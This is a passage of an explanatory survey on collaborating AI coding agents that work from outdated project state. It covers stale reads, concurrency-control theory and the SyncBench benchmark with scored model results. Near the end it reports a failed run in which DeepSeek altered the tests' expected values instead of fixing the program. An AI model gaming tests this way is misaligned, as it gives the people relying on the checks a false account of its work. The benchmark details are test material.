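# Out-of-sync failures among collaborating AI agents: causes, benchmarks and remedies

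## What it means for an agent to be out of sync

An AI agent is out of sync when it works from an outdated understanding of a shared project because someone changed the project and the agent missed the change. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by calling tools to read and edit files, run commands and run tests. The project may be a code repository, a document or a running server. These are examples of shared state, which is anything that several agents or people can read and change. Human programmers have long had the same problem when working together. Researchers began studying it in AI agents in 2025 and 2026, as running several coding agents on one codebase became common.

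*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two agents and two files. The file `utils.py` holds functions that the rest of a program uses, including one named `f_A`. Agent A has to write a new feature in `main.py`. It opens `utils.py`, sees `f_A` and starts writing code that imports and calls it. Meanwhile, Agent B, whose job is to tidy up `utils.py`, renames the function to `func_A` and saves the file. Agent A has no reason to look at `utils.py` again, so it finishes `main.py` and saves it with the old name. The next time the program runs, Python can't find `f_A` in `utils.py` and stops with an error.

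The failure was a stale read, meaning that A acted on something that had changed since A read it. Neither agent made a mistake on its own. A called a function that existed when A looked. Even if B had searched the project for calls to `f_A` before renaming it, B would have found none in `main.py`, because A had not saved its code yet.

### Why the old picture persists

During a session, everything a model knows about the project is in its context, the running text that holds its instructions, its tool calls, their results and its own output. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this context as append-only. Each step adds text at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged, partly so that the model can reuse computation it has already done. The result of a read therefore stays in the context as what the paper calls a "fixed premise". An agent that reads a value as v0 goes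 on treating it as v0 after someone has set it to v1. Only another read or a message about the change arriving in its context can correct the premise.

*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) formalizes the same point. An observation that an agent made at step i is stale at a later step j if it is still in the context and a fresh read of the same source would return something different. In the paper's example, an agent that maintains a web shop's code reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent's knowledge. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

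They also measured the effect on 40 questions whose answers lay in a folder of documents. They planted a false fact in a file, let the agent read it, and restored the true text immediately afterwards. When nobody tampered with the files, all three models tested answered all 40 questions correctly. With the switch, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro 24 and GLM 5.2 15, even though the agents could reopen the files. These results show how strongly an outdated reading in the context can influence an agent's answers. They don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work, because the experiment always changed the file right after the agent read it.

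A message about a change helps only if the agent acts on it. In another condition, the agent received an alert that a certain file had changed, but not what the change was. In the GLM 5.2 runs, agents that reread the file after the alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, while those that had the alert in view but did not reread the file were right in 2 of 8. These numbers are small, but the gap is wide. Outdated readings also carry over into the plans and summaries an agent builds on them, and the repair tool that Liu and colleagues propose does not correct those. Agent A could receive a fresh copy of `utils.py` and still have a plan from three steps earlier that includes a call to `f_A`.

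Even a new read can mix current and outdated information. Many coding agents query a code-search service that keeps its own index of the project, and parts of that index can lag behind the files. In *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, Shi (2026) renamed a function and queried such services immediately afterwards. Two released tools each returned mixed answers in all 30 trials. The source text was new, but the accompanying list of which function calls which was old. (One of the tools does not refresh its index automatically in the workflow tested, so its result was almost certain in advance.) Shi distinguishes this from ordinary staleness, in which the whole answer is old but consistent. A mixed answer describes a version of the project that never existed, and it can pass for current because its most visible parts are current.

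### SyncMind's definition

The formal definition of the whole problem comes from Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SyncMind*, who mean it to cover people as well as AI agents. S stands for the true state of the project and B for the agent's belief state, which is what the agent takes the project to be. The agent begins its task at time T_i. At a later time T_k it is out of sync if any one of these conditions holds:

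- **Knowledge gap:** at some time T_j between T_i and T_k there was an update U that the agent does not know about.
- **State mismatch:** B_k ≠ S_k, so the agent's belief differs from the true state.
- **Task failure:** work that the agent completes on the basis of B_k does not do what it should in S_k.

The renaming case meets all three. U is B's rename, A still believes in `f_A`, and the import breaks.

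Recovery takes three steps as well. The agent has to identify U as the cause of the mismatch, find out what U changed, and update its belief so that B_n = S_n at some later time T_n. For agent A, that means tracing the error to the missing name, discovering that `func_A` is the old function under a new name rather than a replacement, and correcting its picture of `utils.py`. It must then fix the call in `main.py`.

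Any one of these conditions is enough for an agent to count as out of sync, but they differ in strength. A knowledge gap may be harmless. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, another agent appends a line to a log file that A once scanned, and A loses nothing by missing the update. A colleague may also make a change and undo it before T_k, which leaves a gap but no mismatch. State mismatch, taken literally, is almost always present, because no agent reads the whole of a large repository and so B can hardly ever equal S. The condition is useful only when applied to the parts of S on which the task depends. Task failure is also too broad, since it includes an agent that missed nothing but wrote a bad function. The text around the definition excludes this case by attributing the divergence to missed updates from other team members. The term is most useful in that narrower sense, where the agent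 missed a change that made false something its task relies on.

A mismatch of that harmful kind can still go unnoticed for a long time. Lyu and colleagues recorded a case on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs a set of services. A faulty update had left several services on a bad software image. Agent A had to find and repair all of them. Agent B had to prepare a "canary", a trial copy of one service that would later take a small share of real traffic. A listed the affected services before the canary existed. B copied the service's image less than four seconds before A repaired it. Both reported success, and the cluster was left with a canary built on the bad image, switched off and raising no alarm until the next release. A's closing check even listed the new canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix. Had the agents worked one after the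 other, in either order, the canary would have ended up on the good image. (Serializability is the name for the guarantee that a concurrent run ends as some such one-after-another run would have.)

### Repositories, merges and conflicts

Most of the evidence about out-of-sync agents comes from code, and most of that code is stored in Git, the standard system for keeping versions of a project. A repository is the project's files together with their history. A commit is a saved snapshot of the files, linked to the snapshot before it. A branch is a line of commits that can grow without changing the others, and merging combines two branches. Git's manual defines a worktree as a working copy of the files plus some bookkeeping. One repository can have several worktrees, each on its own branch. Two agents in separate worktrees do not see each other's unfinished edits.

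Git merges branches by comparing text. It automatically combines changes to different parts of a file, but a person has to resolve changes to the same area, as explained in *Resolving Conflicts*, a help page for the popular Git interface Magit. These overlapping changes are called textual conflicts, and Git reports them. A semantic conflict is harder to catch because the two edits merge cleanly but don't work together. The renaming case would be a semantic conflict if agents A and B worked on separate branches. They edited different files, so Git would merge their changes without reporting a conflict.

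Human teams know this conflict well. *Can Pre-trained Language Models be Used to Resolve Textual and Semantic Merge Conflicts?* (Zhang, Mytkowicz and colleagues, 2021) studied it in Microsoft Edge, a browser built on a copy of the open-source project Chromium that regularly takes in Chromium's changes. Chromium's developers renamed the function `IsIncognito` to `GetIncognito`, but some of Edge's own code still called the old name, so the merge went through and the resulting code would not compile. Between August 2020 and April 2021, the researchers collected 379 conflicts of this general type, all from Edge.

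When changes conflict, a compiler error is the better outcome because it is easy to notice. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example, adapted from the Java library Jsoup, in which a piece of code made the same clean-up call twice. Two developers noticed the redundancy and each deleted one call, but they deleted different ones. The merged code compiled but no longer did the clean-up.

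An update can be lost without a merge. Yang and colleagues describe two agents that read the same version of `utils.py` and edit different functions. Each writes the whole file back, so the later write erases the earlier agent's work without warning. If the agents had worked on separate branches, Git would have kept both edits because they change different parts of the file, but separate branches would not solve the problem with the rename.

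These conflicts are between two edits, whereas being out of sync concerns what one participant believes. Two agents can edit the same line even when each knows exactly what the other is doing. The web-shop agent edited nothing, so its answer couldn't conflict with anything, but it was still out of sync.

### How benchmarks score the result

No one can observe an agent's belief state directly, so benchmarks test the code it produces. They use unit tests, which are short programs that run one piece of code and check that it behaves as it should. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for repair tasks. A task counts as resolved only if the final code passes every test in two groups, those that failed before the agent started and those that already passed. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. When two agents build two features, the benchmark merges their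 work and runs the tests for both features on the merged code.

The method is repeatable and needs no human judge, but it detects only what the tests check. Guo and colleagues distinguish cases where the outdated code makes a passing test fail from cases where the tests pass either way and the difference lies deeper in their output. They warn that the second kind can accumulate and cause trouble later, but their benchmark, SyncBench, contains only the first kind. A good score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how well an agent handles mismatches that don't yet break anything.

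### Skill, goals and beliefs about a partner

A failed test does not show whether an agent was out of sync or just not good enough at the task. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) controls for skill by giving one agent both halves of a job that two agents otherwise share. If a model can do the whole job alone but two copies of it fail together, lack of coding skill is unlikely to be the reason. The coordination gap is the difference between the solo and paired success rates. It includes every kind of problem that comes from sharing work, not just stale beliefs.

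Collaborators' goals can also conflict. In *SWE-Touch*, a simulated user edits the code while the agent works, and the agent receives a message about each edit. Tan and colleagues chose edits that clash with the task, so even the correct repair fails its tests if the user's edit stays in place. An agent that fully understands the edit must still decide whether to keep it, which is a different problem from not knowing about it. *CooperBench* rules out conflicting goals by using compatible features. Its researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features and checked that it passes all the tests.

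An out-of-sync agent can be wrong about the work or about its partner. Agent A was wrong about the work, because it had a false belief about what `utils.py` contained, and opening the file would have corrected it. Khatua and colleagues draw on failed runs to describe three ways an agent comes to be wrong about its partner. In a communication failure, the agents do not get the necessary information across, as when one asks which approach the other prefers and gets no answer. In a commitment failure, an agent does not do what it promised. One agent said it would add a check at particular lines of a file and later reported it finished, but the merged code did not contain it. In an expectation failure, the partner has clearly stated what it is doing, but the agent carries on as if that work did not exist.

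Rereading does little to protect an agent from a partner's broken promise when the partner's code is on a separate branch that the agent can't access, because the agent can rely only on what the partner says. Expectation failures fit even less well with the simple account of stale context, in which a message corrects the agent's premise. In these failures, the agent received an accurate message but did not use it.

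## Theory: how concurrent work produces stale beliefs

Yang and colleagues argue that many of the failures researchers usually blame on poor coordination or communication among agents are concurrency failures. Agents read and change the same things at the same time, and the order in which their steps happen to fall produces a result that nobody intended. Since the 1970s, database researchers have developed methods, called concurrency control, to keep simultaneous users from spoiling each other's work. Yang and colleagues want builders of multi-agent systems to adapt these methods. Their argument concerns agents that think for long stretches while sharing something that can change. The paper acknowledges that agents with separate inputs face less of this risk.

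### Agents, reads and writes

The paper's model has n agents and one shared environment, E. Each agent has a private state, consisting of its context and reasoning, which only that agent can change directly. Everything that other agents can change belongs to E. An action that leaves E unchanged, such as opening a file, is a read. An action that changes E, such as saving a file, is a write. Sending a message is also a write because it changes the recipient's mailbox. Thinking doesn't change E, but it takes time, and other agents can change E in the meantime.

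Yang and colleagues take two requirements from database theory, consistency and isolation. Consistency requires that the combined effects of all the agents' actions be compatible, and that an action based on an observation still be valid when the agent carries it out. Isolation requires that each agent be able to work as if it were alone, without seeing another agent's half-finished changes. Renaming the function in `utils.py` violated both. Agent A's import was incompatible with B's new name, and B's write invalidated something that A had read and was still using.

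Because messages count as writes, the model also covers failures in conversation. In a "stale correction", agent A sends everyone a plan and B sends a correction, but C has already started carrying out the original. In an "action-message desynchronization", which the paper illustrates with agents playing Minecraft, an agent acts on a message about the game world that another agent's action has since made false. For example, an agent might walk to a chest for iron that a teammate reported, when a third agent has already emptied the chest.

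Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines the stale read precisely enough for a program to find it in a log. Suppose an agent reads an item at time t₁ and writes its result at time t₃. The read is stale if another agent wrote a different value to the item at a time t₂ between t₁ and t₃.

This definition does not require that the newer value would have changed the agent's decision. To measure how often it would have, Khan took stale reads from logged runs, gave the agents the newer value instead, and compared their decisions. A reviewer agent assessing a shared document decided differently in all 43 cases, and an engineer agent did so in 18 of 33. An editor agent, whose writing didn't depend on what it had read, did so in none of 100. In every case the agent had read the item before anyone had filled it in. This is an extreme kind of staleness, so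 the rates may not carry over to ordinary edits. Still, the roles differ enough to show that counting stale reads can greatly overstate the harm.

### The time between reading and acting

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a difference in speed. Inference, the model's generation of text and reasoning, takes seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. A conventional program that reads a value and writes its result a few milliseconds later leaves others little time to change the value in between. An agent may read a file and spend several minutes on inference before writing, which leaves others much more time to change the file.

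The contrast is fair for opening a small file but too sharp for tool calls in general. *TraceLab* (2026) timed 253,391 tool calls by the coding agent Codex. They took 418 hours, an average of about six seconds each, although one tool, which sends input to running programs, accounted for 315 of those hours. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), test runs took the largest share of the time agents spent on shell commands. Estimates of how running time divides between inference and tools vary with the work. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts inference at 71 to 98%, whereas *TomasuLLM* (2026) puts tools at 35% on one set of coding tasks and 40% on a set of command-line tasks.

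Information an agent has read can go out of date at any point before the last action that relies on it. A ten-minute test run during that period leaves as much time for this to happen as ten minutes of thinking.

A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of scale. Suppose each of agent A's n − 1 peers makes changes that matter to A at random moments, at an average rate of r per minute. The chance that one peer makes no such change during a window of w minutes is exp(−rw). If the peers act independently, the chance that none of them does is the product of n − 1 such terms, so the chance of at least one relevant change is:

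P = 1 − exp(−r(n − 1)w)

With four agents, a rate of 0.05 per minute (one relevant change per peer every 20 minutes) and a thinking window of five minutes, r(n − 1)w is 0.75 and P is about 53%. With a window of ten milliseconds, P would be about 1 in 40,000. If A still relies on a file it read half an hour ago, P is about 99%.

The assumption of independence ignores several patterns in how agents work. Agents tend to make changes in bursts, saving several files within a minute and then pausing. For the same average rate, bursts leave more windows undisturbed than the formula predicts. Starting together on parts of one plan has the opposite effect, because the agents all read the same files at the beginning and save their work near the end, so most of them have old readings when the changes arrive. Agents may also respond to each other, for instance by avoiding a file that a teammate has said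 it is editing. Finally, r covers only changes that matter to A. Nobody knows this rate in advance, and judging by Khan's results, it depends heavily on A's role.

### Serializability and the canary

Deciding whether a concurrent run went wrong requires a standard of correctness. Lyu and colleagues use serializability, under which a run is correct if it matches the same agents working one after another in at least one order. A run matches an order if each agent saw at every read what it would have seen at its place in that order, and every object ended up as that order would have left it.

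Trying out every order is slow, since ten agents have more than three million of them. Database theory therefore uses a precedence graph, which has a point for each agent and an arrow from X to Y wherever X has to come before Y. Such an arrow arises when Y reads something X wrote, when Y overwrites something X wrote, or when Y overwrites something X had read. If the arrows form no loop, the run is serializable. A loop means that X would have to come both before and after Y. (In rare cases a run with a loop still matches some serial order, so it is worth checking the outcome as well.)

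The canary case from the Kubernetes cluster shows the method at work. The services that agent A had to repair were `geo`, `profile` and `reservation`, and agent B's canary, `geo-canary`, was a copy of `geo`. Lyu and colleagues recorded this sequence:

| Time | Event | What is now out of date |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 s | With the faulty update in place, A lists the services and finds three to repair | Nothing |
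| 4.5 s | B reads the image of `geo`, which is still the bad one | Nothing |
| 6.1 s | B creates `geo-canary` with the image it read | A's list, which lacks the canary |
| 8.2 s | A restores the good image on its three services | B's reading of `geo` |

B read the image of `geo` before A overwrote it, so B has to come before A. But A read the list of services before B added to it, so A also has to come before B, which makes the required order a loop.

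The outcome confirms this, because no serial order could have left the canary on the bad image. If A had worked first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had worked first, A would have found the canary among the faulty services and repaired it with the rest.

A common precaution is to have each agent change different things. According to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code instructs the agents in a team to work on separate sets of files. The canary run followed that rule, since A changed only the three existing services and B only created a new one. Problems arose because each agent read something the other was about to change. B relied on an image that A was about to replace, and A relied on a list that B was about to extend. The renamed function has the same structure, with A writing only `main.py` and B only `utils.py`. To prevent such cases, a division of labour would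 also have to stop agents from reading what others are changing. That is hard to arrange in advance when agents search a whole repository to find what they need.

Lyu and colleagues actually ran the agents, but they set up the conflict deliberately. A's task came from AIOpsLab, an existing benchmark whose tasks never compete for the same object, so the researchers wrote a second task that would clash with it. The case therefore shows that two agents can each do a reasonable job and still leave a wrong result, but not how often this happens.

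### Locking and starting over

Two-phase locking, one of two classic ways databases guarantee serializability, makes participants wait. An agent takes a shared lock on anything before reading it and an exclusive lock before changing it, and keeps all its locks until it finishes. Several agents can hold shared locks on the same file, but none can change it until the others have released theirs.

In the canary case, A would hold a shared lock on the list of services and B a shared lock on `geo`. B could not add the canary until A had finished, and A could not repair `geo` until B had finished. Each would wait for the other forever, which is called deadlock. The system would have to stop one of them, undo its changes and restart it. This happened when Lyu and colleagues replayed the case with locks.

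Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without locks and checks for conflicts at the end. The system records what each agent reads and holds the agent's changes in a private buffer. When the agent finishes, the system checks whether anyone else has changed something the agent read. If nobody has, all the agent's changes take effect together; otherwise, the system discards them and the agent starts over. In the canary case, if A finishes first, B fails its check because the image of `geo` has changed, and B copies the good image on its second attempt.

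Both methods remain correct when the participants are agents, but they assume that work is short and easy to repeat. A database transaction often lasts milliseconds. Under locking, if an agent thinks for five minutes, then for at least that long others cannot change anything it has read. Under optimistic control, the agent loses those five minutes of work if the check fails.

Broad reading makes this worse. Agents search entire repositories and list entire clusters to orient themselves, so they lock far more than they use, or fail their final check because of changes that don't affect their work. An agent that scanned a log file once could block another agent from writing to it, or have to start over because the file changed.

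The formula above gives a rough estimate of how often an agent has to start over. An attempt succeeds with probability exp(−r(n − 1)w), so an agent needs exp(r(n − 1)w) attempts on average, which is about 2.1 for the five-minute window and 90 for a half-hour window. The second figure is unrealistically high, because an attempt fails only when another agent has finished, and agents that keep starting over finish less often. Still, the number of attempts can rise quickly with the length of a task.

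Optimistic control and locking are also harder to use on live systems. Optimistic control holds changes back until the final check, but an agent debugging a running cluster needs its changes to take effect at once to see what they do. Locking has to undo the changes of an agent that it stops, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how often agents collide and on whether it is worse to wait or to repeat work. Lyu and colleagues replace both methods with a system that notifies an agent of a relevant change and leaves the repair to the agent.

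### Would something simpler be enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the need for concurrency control, because with enough agents a conflict becomes almost certain, however good the model. Some researchers expect capable agents to resolve their conflicts by talking instead, but Yang and colleagues object that negotiating in ordinary language uses expensive inference, and that nobody can debug or audit coordination that exists only in a model's weights.

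The claim about near-certainty assumes that r stays the same as n grows, in which case P does approach 1. But if a larger team divides a fixed amount of work, each member may make fewer relevant changes. If r falls in proportion to 1/(n − 1), P does not rise.

A conflict also doesn't always lead to failure, since a better model may reread a file before relying on it or notice a clash and repair it. In the canary case, A's closing check listed the new canary, and a more thorough agent could have looked at its image, so Lyu and colleagues' claim that no stronger model would have acted differently seems doubtful.

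Even better models cannot prevent some conflicts, however. An agent may reread `utils.py` just before it saves `main.py`, and agent B may rename the function between those two steps. Preventing this requires a tool that checks and saves in a single indivisible step. There is therefore still a case for some support outside the model, even if the argument from growing numbers fails.

The paper rejects the view that existing database methods are enough, arguing that agents work with meaning rather than fixed operations, that they behave unpredictably, and that repeating their work costs far too much. Unpredictability is the weakest of these reasons, because serializability requires a run to match some serial order but does not require an agent to make the same choices twice.

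The argument from cost is stronger but depends on the workload. In Khan's tests, which used short sessions with few shared items, locking cost at most 2.3 times as much as running without protection.

A more basic obstacle may be that the system often cannot detect what an agent has read. A final check cannot catch a change to information if the system has no record of the agent reading it. *S-Bus* (2026), Khan's earlier system that applies optimistic concurrency control to agents, could detect only 26.1% of their reads on one workload.

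The third alternative is eventual convergence. Some collaborative editors use conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which merge simultaneous edits automatically so that every copy of a document ends up the same. In their most convincing reply, Yang and colleagues object that matching copies can all contain the same error. After the rename, every copy could have a `utils.py` that defines `func_A` and a `main.py` that calls `f_A`, and the program would still crash.

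Systems built on CRDTs support this. *CodeCRDT* (2025), in which agents write code in a shared CRDT document, lists semantic conflicts among the failures that remain. *AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) combined automatic merging with tools that let agents claim files, post their status and broadcast messages, and concluded that coordination mattered more than the merging.

### How many failures are concurrency failures?

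To show that the problem is widespread, Yang and colleagues list failure rates from earlier studies and attribute each to a concurrency problem. From one study, they attribute "premature submission" (37.2%) to missing synchronization and "consensus failure" (29.9%) to conflicting states, for a total of 67.1% of failures. They also cite a figure of 36.9% for "inter-agent misalignment" from MAST, a taxonomy of the ways multi-agent systems fail, and attribute it to stale reads and inconsistent state.

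The first two figures come from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the position paper. They are shares of all the runs analysed, including successful ones, and 67 runs had both problems, so their sum is not a share of failures. A bigger problem is attributing these failures to concurrency. Each agent held its own portion of data that nobody else changed, and the agents worked in synchronized rounds. Yang and colleagues themselves describe separate inputs like these as less exposed to concurrency problems. An agent that submitted an answer after hearing from 28 of 100 peers had too little information, but what it had was not out of date. Making it wait for the others might have helped, but *Silo-Bench* did not test that, and it attributes the failures to poor reasoning about the information the agents had gathered.

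Khan tested the connection with MAST directly by converting the annotated logs published with the taxonomy into sequences of reads and writes and searching them for stale reads. The conversion worked for 600 of 1,242 logs, and none of those contained a stale read. Few even had an agent reading something that another agent could change before the first agent wrote. The other 642 logs remain untested. Khan also identified shared items partly by the name of the tool that accessed them, which might miss a file that one tool read and another changed. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stale reads cause a whole category of failures in the taxonomy.

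Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Yang and colleagues treat a mailbox as shared state, so they count a message that arrives too late as a concurrency failure, whereas Khan searched for changes to shared items. The broader definition is legitimate, but it makes it easy to describe almost any misunderstanding between agents as a problem with reads and writes. A more useful test is whether locking, checking or a forced wait would have prevented the failure. These measures could have prevented the broken import and the bad canary, but they would not help when an agent receives an accurate message from its partner and ignores it.

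Stale reads can be very common when agents do share changeable state. Khan also ran six agent teams modelled on published templates, 100 times each. In one team, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared editable fields for the task, its progress and their notes. Of that team's 100 runs, 89 contained a stale read between different agents. The other five teams shared no such fields, and none of their 500 runs contained one.

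## SyncBench: recovering from an update the agent missed

The canary case was a single run with a conflict that Lyu and colleagues had set up. Measuring how well agents recover from a missed update requires many tasks of the same form, each with a known solution. Guo and colleagues built SyncBench, a collection of such tasks, to go with their definition of being out of sync. It has 24,332 tasks, called instances, drawn from the histories of 21 Python projects on GitHub. In each instance, one function is out of date while the rest of the project is current, and the agent has to update the function to match.

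### Building the instances

The method works for any Python project that has unit tests. The 21 projects in SyncBench include the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the plotting library Matplotlib and the web framework Flask. Guo and colleagues made each instance in four steps:

1. They packaged the project and everything it depends on in a Docker container, an isolated environment in which the tests run under the same conditions every time.
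2. They extracted the project's functions and took the current version of each one as the correct solution.
3. They went back through the Git history of one function until they reached a version that made the tests fail.
4. They put this old version into the project and left everything else up to date.

SyncBench has two sets of instances, which differ in where the outdated function is. In the Caller set (11,621 instances), it is in the test code, so the test no longer matches the program it checks. In the Callee set (12,711 instances), it is a function that the tested code imports. Callee instances should be harder, because the agent has to trace the failure from the test through the imports to its source.

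In one instance, from the code formatter Black, the outdated function is `assert_format`, a test helper that checks whether Black formats a piece of code as expected. The old version lacks options that the current one accepts, so dozens of tests fail with errors about how they call it, even though the formatter itself works. The agent has to repair the helper rather than the formatter.

The researchers then filtered the collection, keeping an instance only if the old function caused at least one error or failed test, more than one test passed with the current function, and the updated and the fully recovered project gave identical test results. This left 8,461 instances. Because the larger models were expensive to run, they evaluated agents on only 300 of these, half from each set, with fewer than 15 from any one project in either set. This cap changes the mix considerably, with the Transformers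 library supplying 21% of the full collection but only 3% of the 300. The public release, *SyncBench* by the account xuehang on Hugging Face, has separate files for the full collection and the 300 but not for the 8,461, so anyone who wants a larger test of the same quality has to repeat the filtering.

SyncBench searches backward through the Git history and skips every old version with which the tests still pass, so it has no silent mismatches and can't show how often a missed update does harm. A function may also have changed many times between the old version and the current one, so the agent may have to catch up on all of those changes at once. An agent working alongside others is more likely to miss one or two changes from the last few minutes.

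### An outdated function in Requests

One Callee instance comes from Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages and other data. Its function `_urllib3_request_context` gathers the settings for a web connection, such as the address, the port and the security certificates to trust. The old version takes two inputs, `request` and `verify`. The current version also takes `client_cert`, a certificate that identifies the user's program, and `poolmanager`, an object that manages reusable connections.

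The rest of the library now passes the function four inputs, but the old version accepts only two, so Python raises a TypeError. Of the project's 329 tests, 131 fail and 196 pass. The other two are a skipped test and one the developers had marked as a known failure. So many tests fail because much of the library's work goes through this function. Several tests that give the library an invalid web address still pass, presumably because it rejects the address before it prepares a connection.

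Adding two names to the list of inputs would stop the TypeErrors but would probably not be enough. The current function also uses the client certificate, treats a folder of trusted certificates differently from a single file, and reuses a prepared security set-up where it can. One of the failing tests checks that connections with different client certificates stay separate, and a function that accepted the certificate but ignored it would probably fail that test.

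Some instances require a larger repair. In one from the plotting library seaborn, the outdated function is `add`, which adds a layer to a chart. The current version accepts a series of data transformations, has new options for labels and legends, and stores each layer in a different form. All 14 tests fail with the old version. The agent has to work out the new design from the surrounding code.

### The agent's task

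At the start, the agent receives the error log and instructions to fix the failure. The instructions don't mention a missed update, although they warn that other files may be under revision. The agent then has up to 30 turns, and in each turn it can choose one of these actions:

- explore or edit the project, which is free;
- submit a solution and name the file and function it changed, which costs $100;
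- ask a collaborator a question, which also costs $100 and is possible only in the collaborative version of the test.

The agent starts with an imaginary $1,000, enough for ten submissions or questions, and fails if it runs out of turns or money. Guo and colleagues set the limit at 30 turns after a pilot with 66 instances, in which GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B solved none within 10 turns. In many of those runs, the agent explored the whole time and never submitted a solution.

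A submission succeeds only if the test command finishes without an error and every test result matches the result for the correct version.

Another language model plays the collaborator. It has both versions of the function, the update history and the full solution, but is instructed to answer only the exact question asked. The agent is encouraged to ask questions and told that they can speed up the task at any turn.

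### How close this comes to an out-of-sync agent

SyncBench barely tests whether an agent would notice a silent mismatch like the one in the canary case, because the agent is given an error log showing the problem before it takes its first step. In a plain-language summary, Guo and colleagues nonetheless list detecting a mismatch among the abilities that SyncBench evaluates.

The log often helps the agent find the cause as well. In the Requests instance, some of the error messages contain the beginning of the outdated function's name. In an instance from the language-processing library spaCy, the log showed the file and line where the function `ensure_path` used a name that no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, solved this instance in 11 turns. It first defined the missing name again, but the tests still failed, and it then rewrote the line that used the name. It attributed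 the fault to a leftover from an older version of Python and never mentioned that a colleague might have changed something. SyncMind's definition of recovery requires the agent to identify the missed update, but an agent can pass SyncBench by ordinary debugging.

The agent in SyncBench also starts with no outdated belief about the project, because it has read neither version of the function. The rolled-back code stands in for that belief. By contrast, *CORVUS* (2026) describes an agent whose stale belief came from its own reading. The agent read `speech_recognition.py`, changed it, and then attempted another edit based on its first reading. That edit failed. All the edits succeeded with the paper's proposed tool, which refreshes the files in the agent's context before every step.

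Rereading the function doesn't help in SyncBench, because the agent gets the outdated version again. The closest real situation is a lost update, in which someone overwrites a colleague's new version of a function with an old copy. The agent has to reconstruct the new version from the tests and the code that calls it, or ask someone who knows it. This is harder than reopening a file, so low scores on SyncBench don't imply that agents would fail as often when they can read the current code.

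### Scoring

SyncBench has five measures. The last column of this table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it could ask the collaborator.

| Measure | Formula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (SR) | instances solved ÷ all instances | 33.70% |
| Localization accuracy (LA) | instances where the agent named the right file or function ÷ all instances | file 61.33%, function 51.93% |
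| Conditional success rate (CSR) | instances both solved and correctly localized ÷ instances correctly localized | file 54.95%, function 64.90% |
| Assistance-seeking rate (ASR) | turns spent asking ÷ all turns | 4.86% |
| Efficiency | turns or money used ÷ turns or money allowed | turns 81.79%, money 59.47% |

The efficiency measure runs against its name, since a lower value means that the agent used less.

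Conditional success is meant to separate skill at repairing code from skill at finding the fault. The published values equal SR divided by LA, which matches the formula only if agents correctly located the fault in every instance they solved. If some agents passed the tests by changing a different function, the published values are too high.

Localization accuracy depends partly on how often an agent submits a solution, because the agent names the file and function when it submits one. Working alone, GPT-4o mini submitted an average of only 0.39 solutions per instance, so it submitted none in at least 61% of instances. Its localization accuracy of 7.97% for functions may reflect these missing submissions as much as any difficulty in finding the fault.

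### Results for seven models from 2024

Guo and colleagues tested three of Meta's Llama models, two models from OpenAI, and one each from DeepSeek and Anthropic. The models all date from 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with collaborator | Right function named alone | Right function named with collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33% | 1.33% | 4.67% | 21.33% |
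| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.67% | 3.33% | 5.00% | 5.67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.99% | 5.32% | 7.97% | 8.31% |
| GPT-4o | 4.00% | 8.00% | 9.33% | 34.67% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 7.33% | 7.67% | 35.00% | 37.33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.33% | 19.00% | 47.33% | 53.67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.18% | 33.70% | 56.35% | 51.93% |

(For Llama 3.1 8B working alone, the separate results for the two sets average 1.00%, not 0.33%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

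In one failed run, on the code checker Pylint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read files for 16 turns, changed how the program creates its output folder, and submitted that as the solution. When that failed, Claude edited several other parts of the program, each time with a new theory of the cause, and reached the turn limit without fixing the fault. In another failed run, on the machine-learning tool MLflow, DeepSeek had seven submissions rejected in 23 turns. At one point it changed the expected values in the tests instead of changing the program. It could ask the collaborator questions but asked none in its first 29 turns.

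Working alone, every model except Claude did worse on Callee than on Caller. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, solved 18.67% of the Caller instances and 14.00% of the Callee instances, while Claude solved 25.41% and 30.94%. The paper attributes Claude's better result on Callee to its superior skill with complicated tasks.

But Claude's percentages don't fit 150 instances per set, since 25.41% of 150 would be 38.1 instances. They fit a total of 181, of which Claude solved 51 alone and 61 with the collaborator. Dividing by half of 181 gives the exact figures for the separate sets. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o mini's results fit a total of 301. The appendix doesn't explain either total. Claude may have been run on fewer instances because it was the most expensive model, at $1.73 per instance, but this is a guess.

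GPT-4o mini's one extra instance hardly matters, but Claude's 119 missing ones could matter a great deal if they were harder or easier than the others. There is some sign that they differed. Working alone, Claude named the right file more often in Callee (77%) than in Caller (51%), whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so far more often in Caller (81%) than in Callee (47%). A different selection of instances, or swapped labels, could explain Claude's unusual pattern just as well as greater skill could. Claude's first place seems secure, however. If its 181 instances are part of the 300 and it had failed all the missing ones, it would still have solved 17.0% alone, just ahead of Llama 3.3 70B.

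### Asking the collaborator

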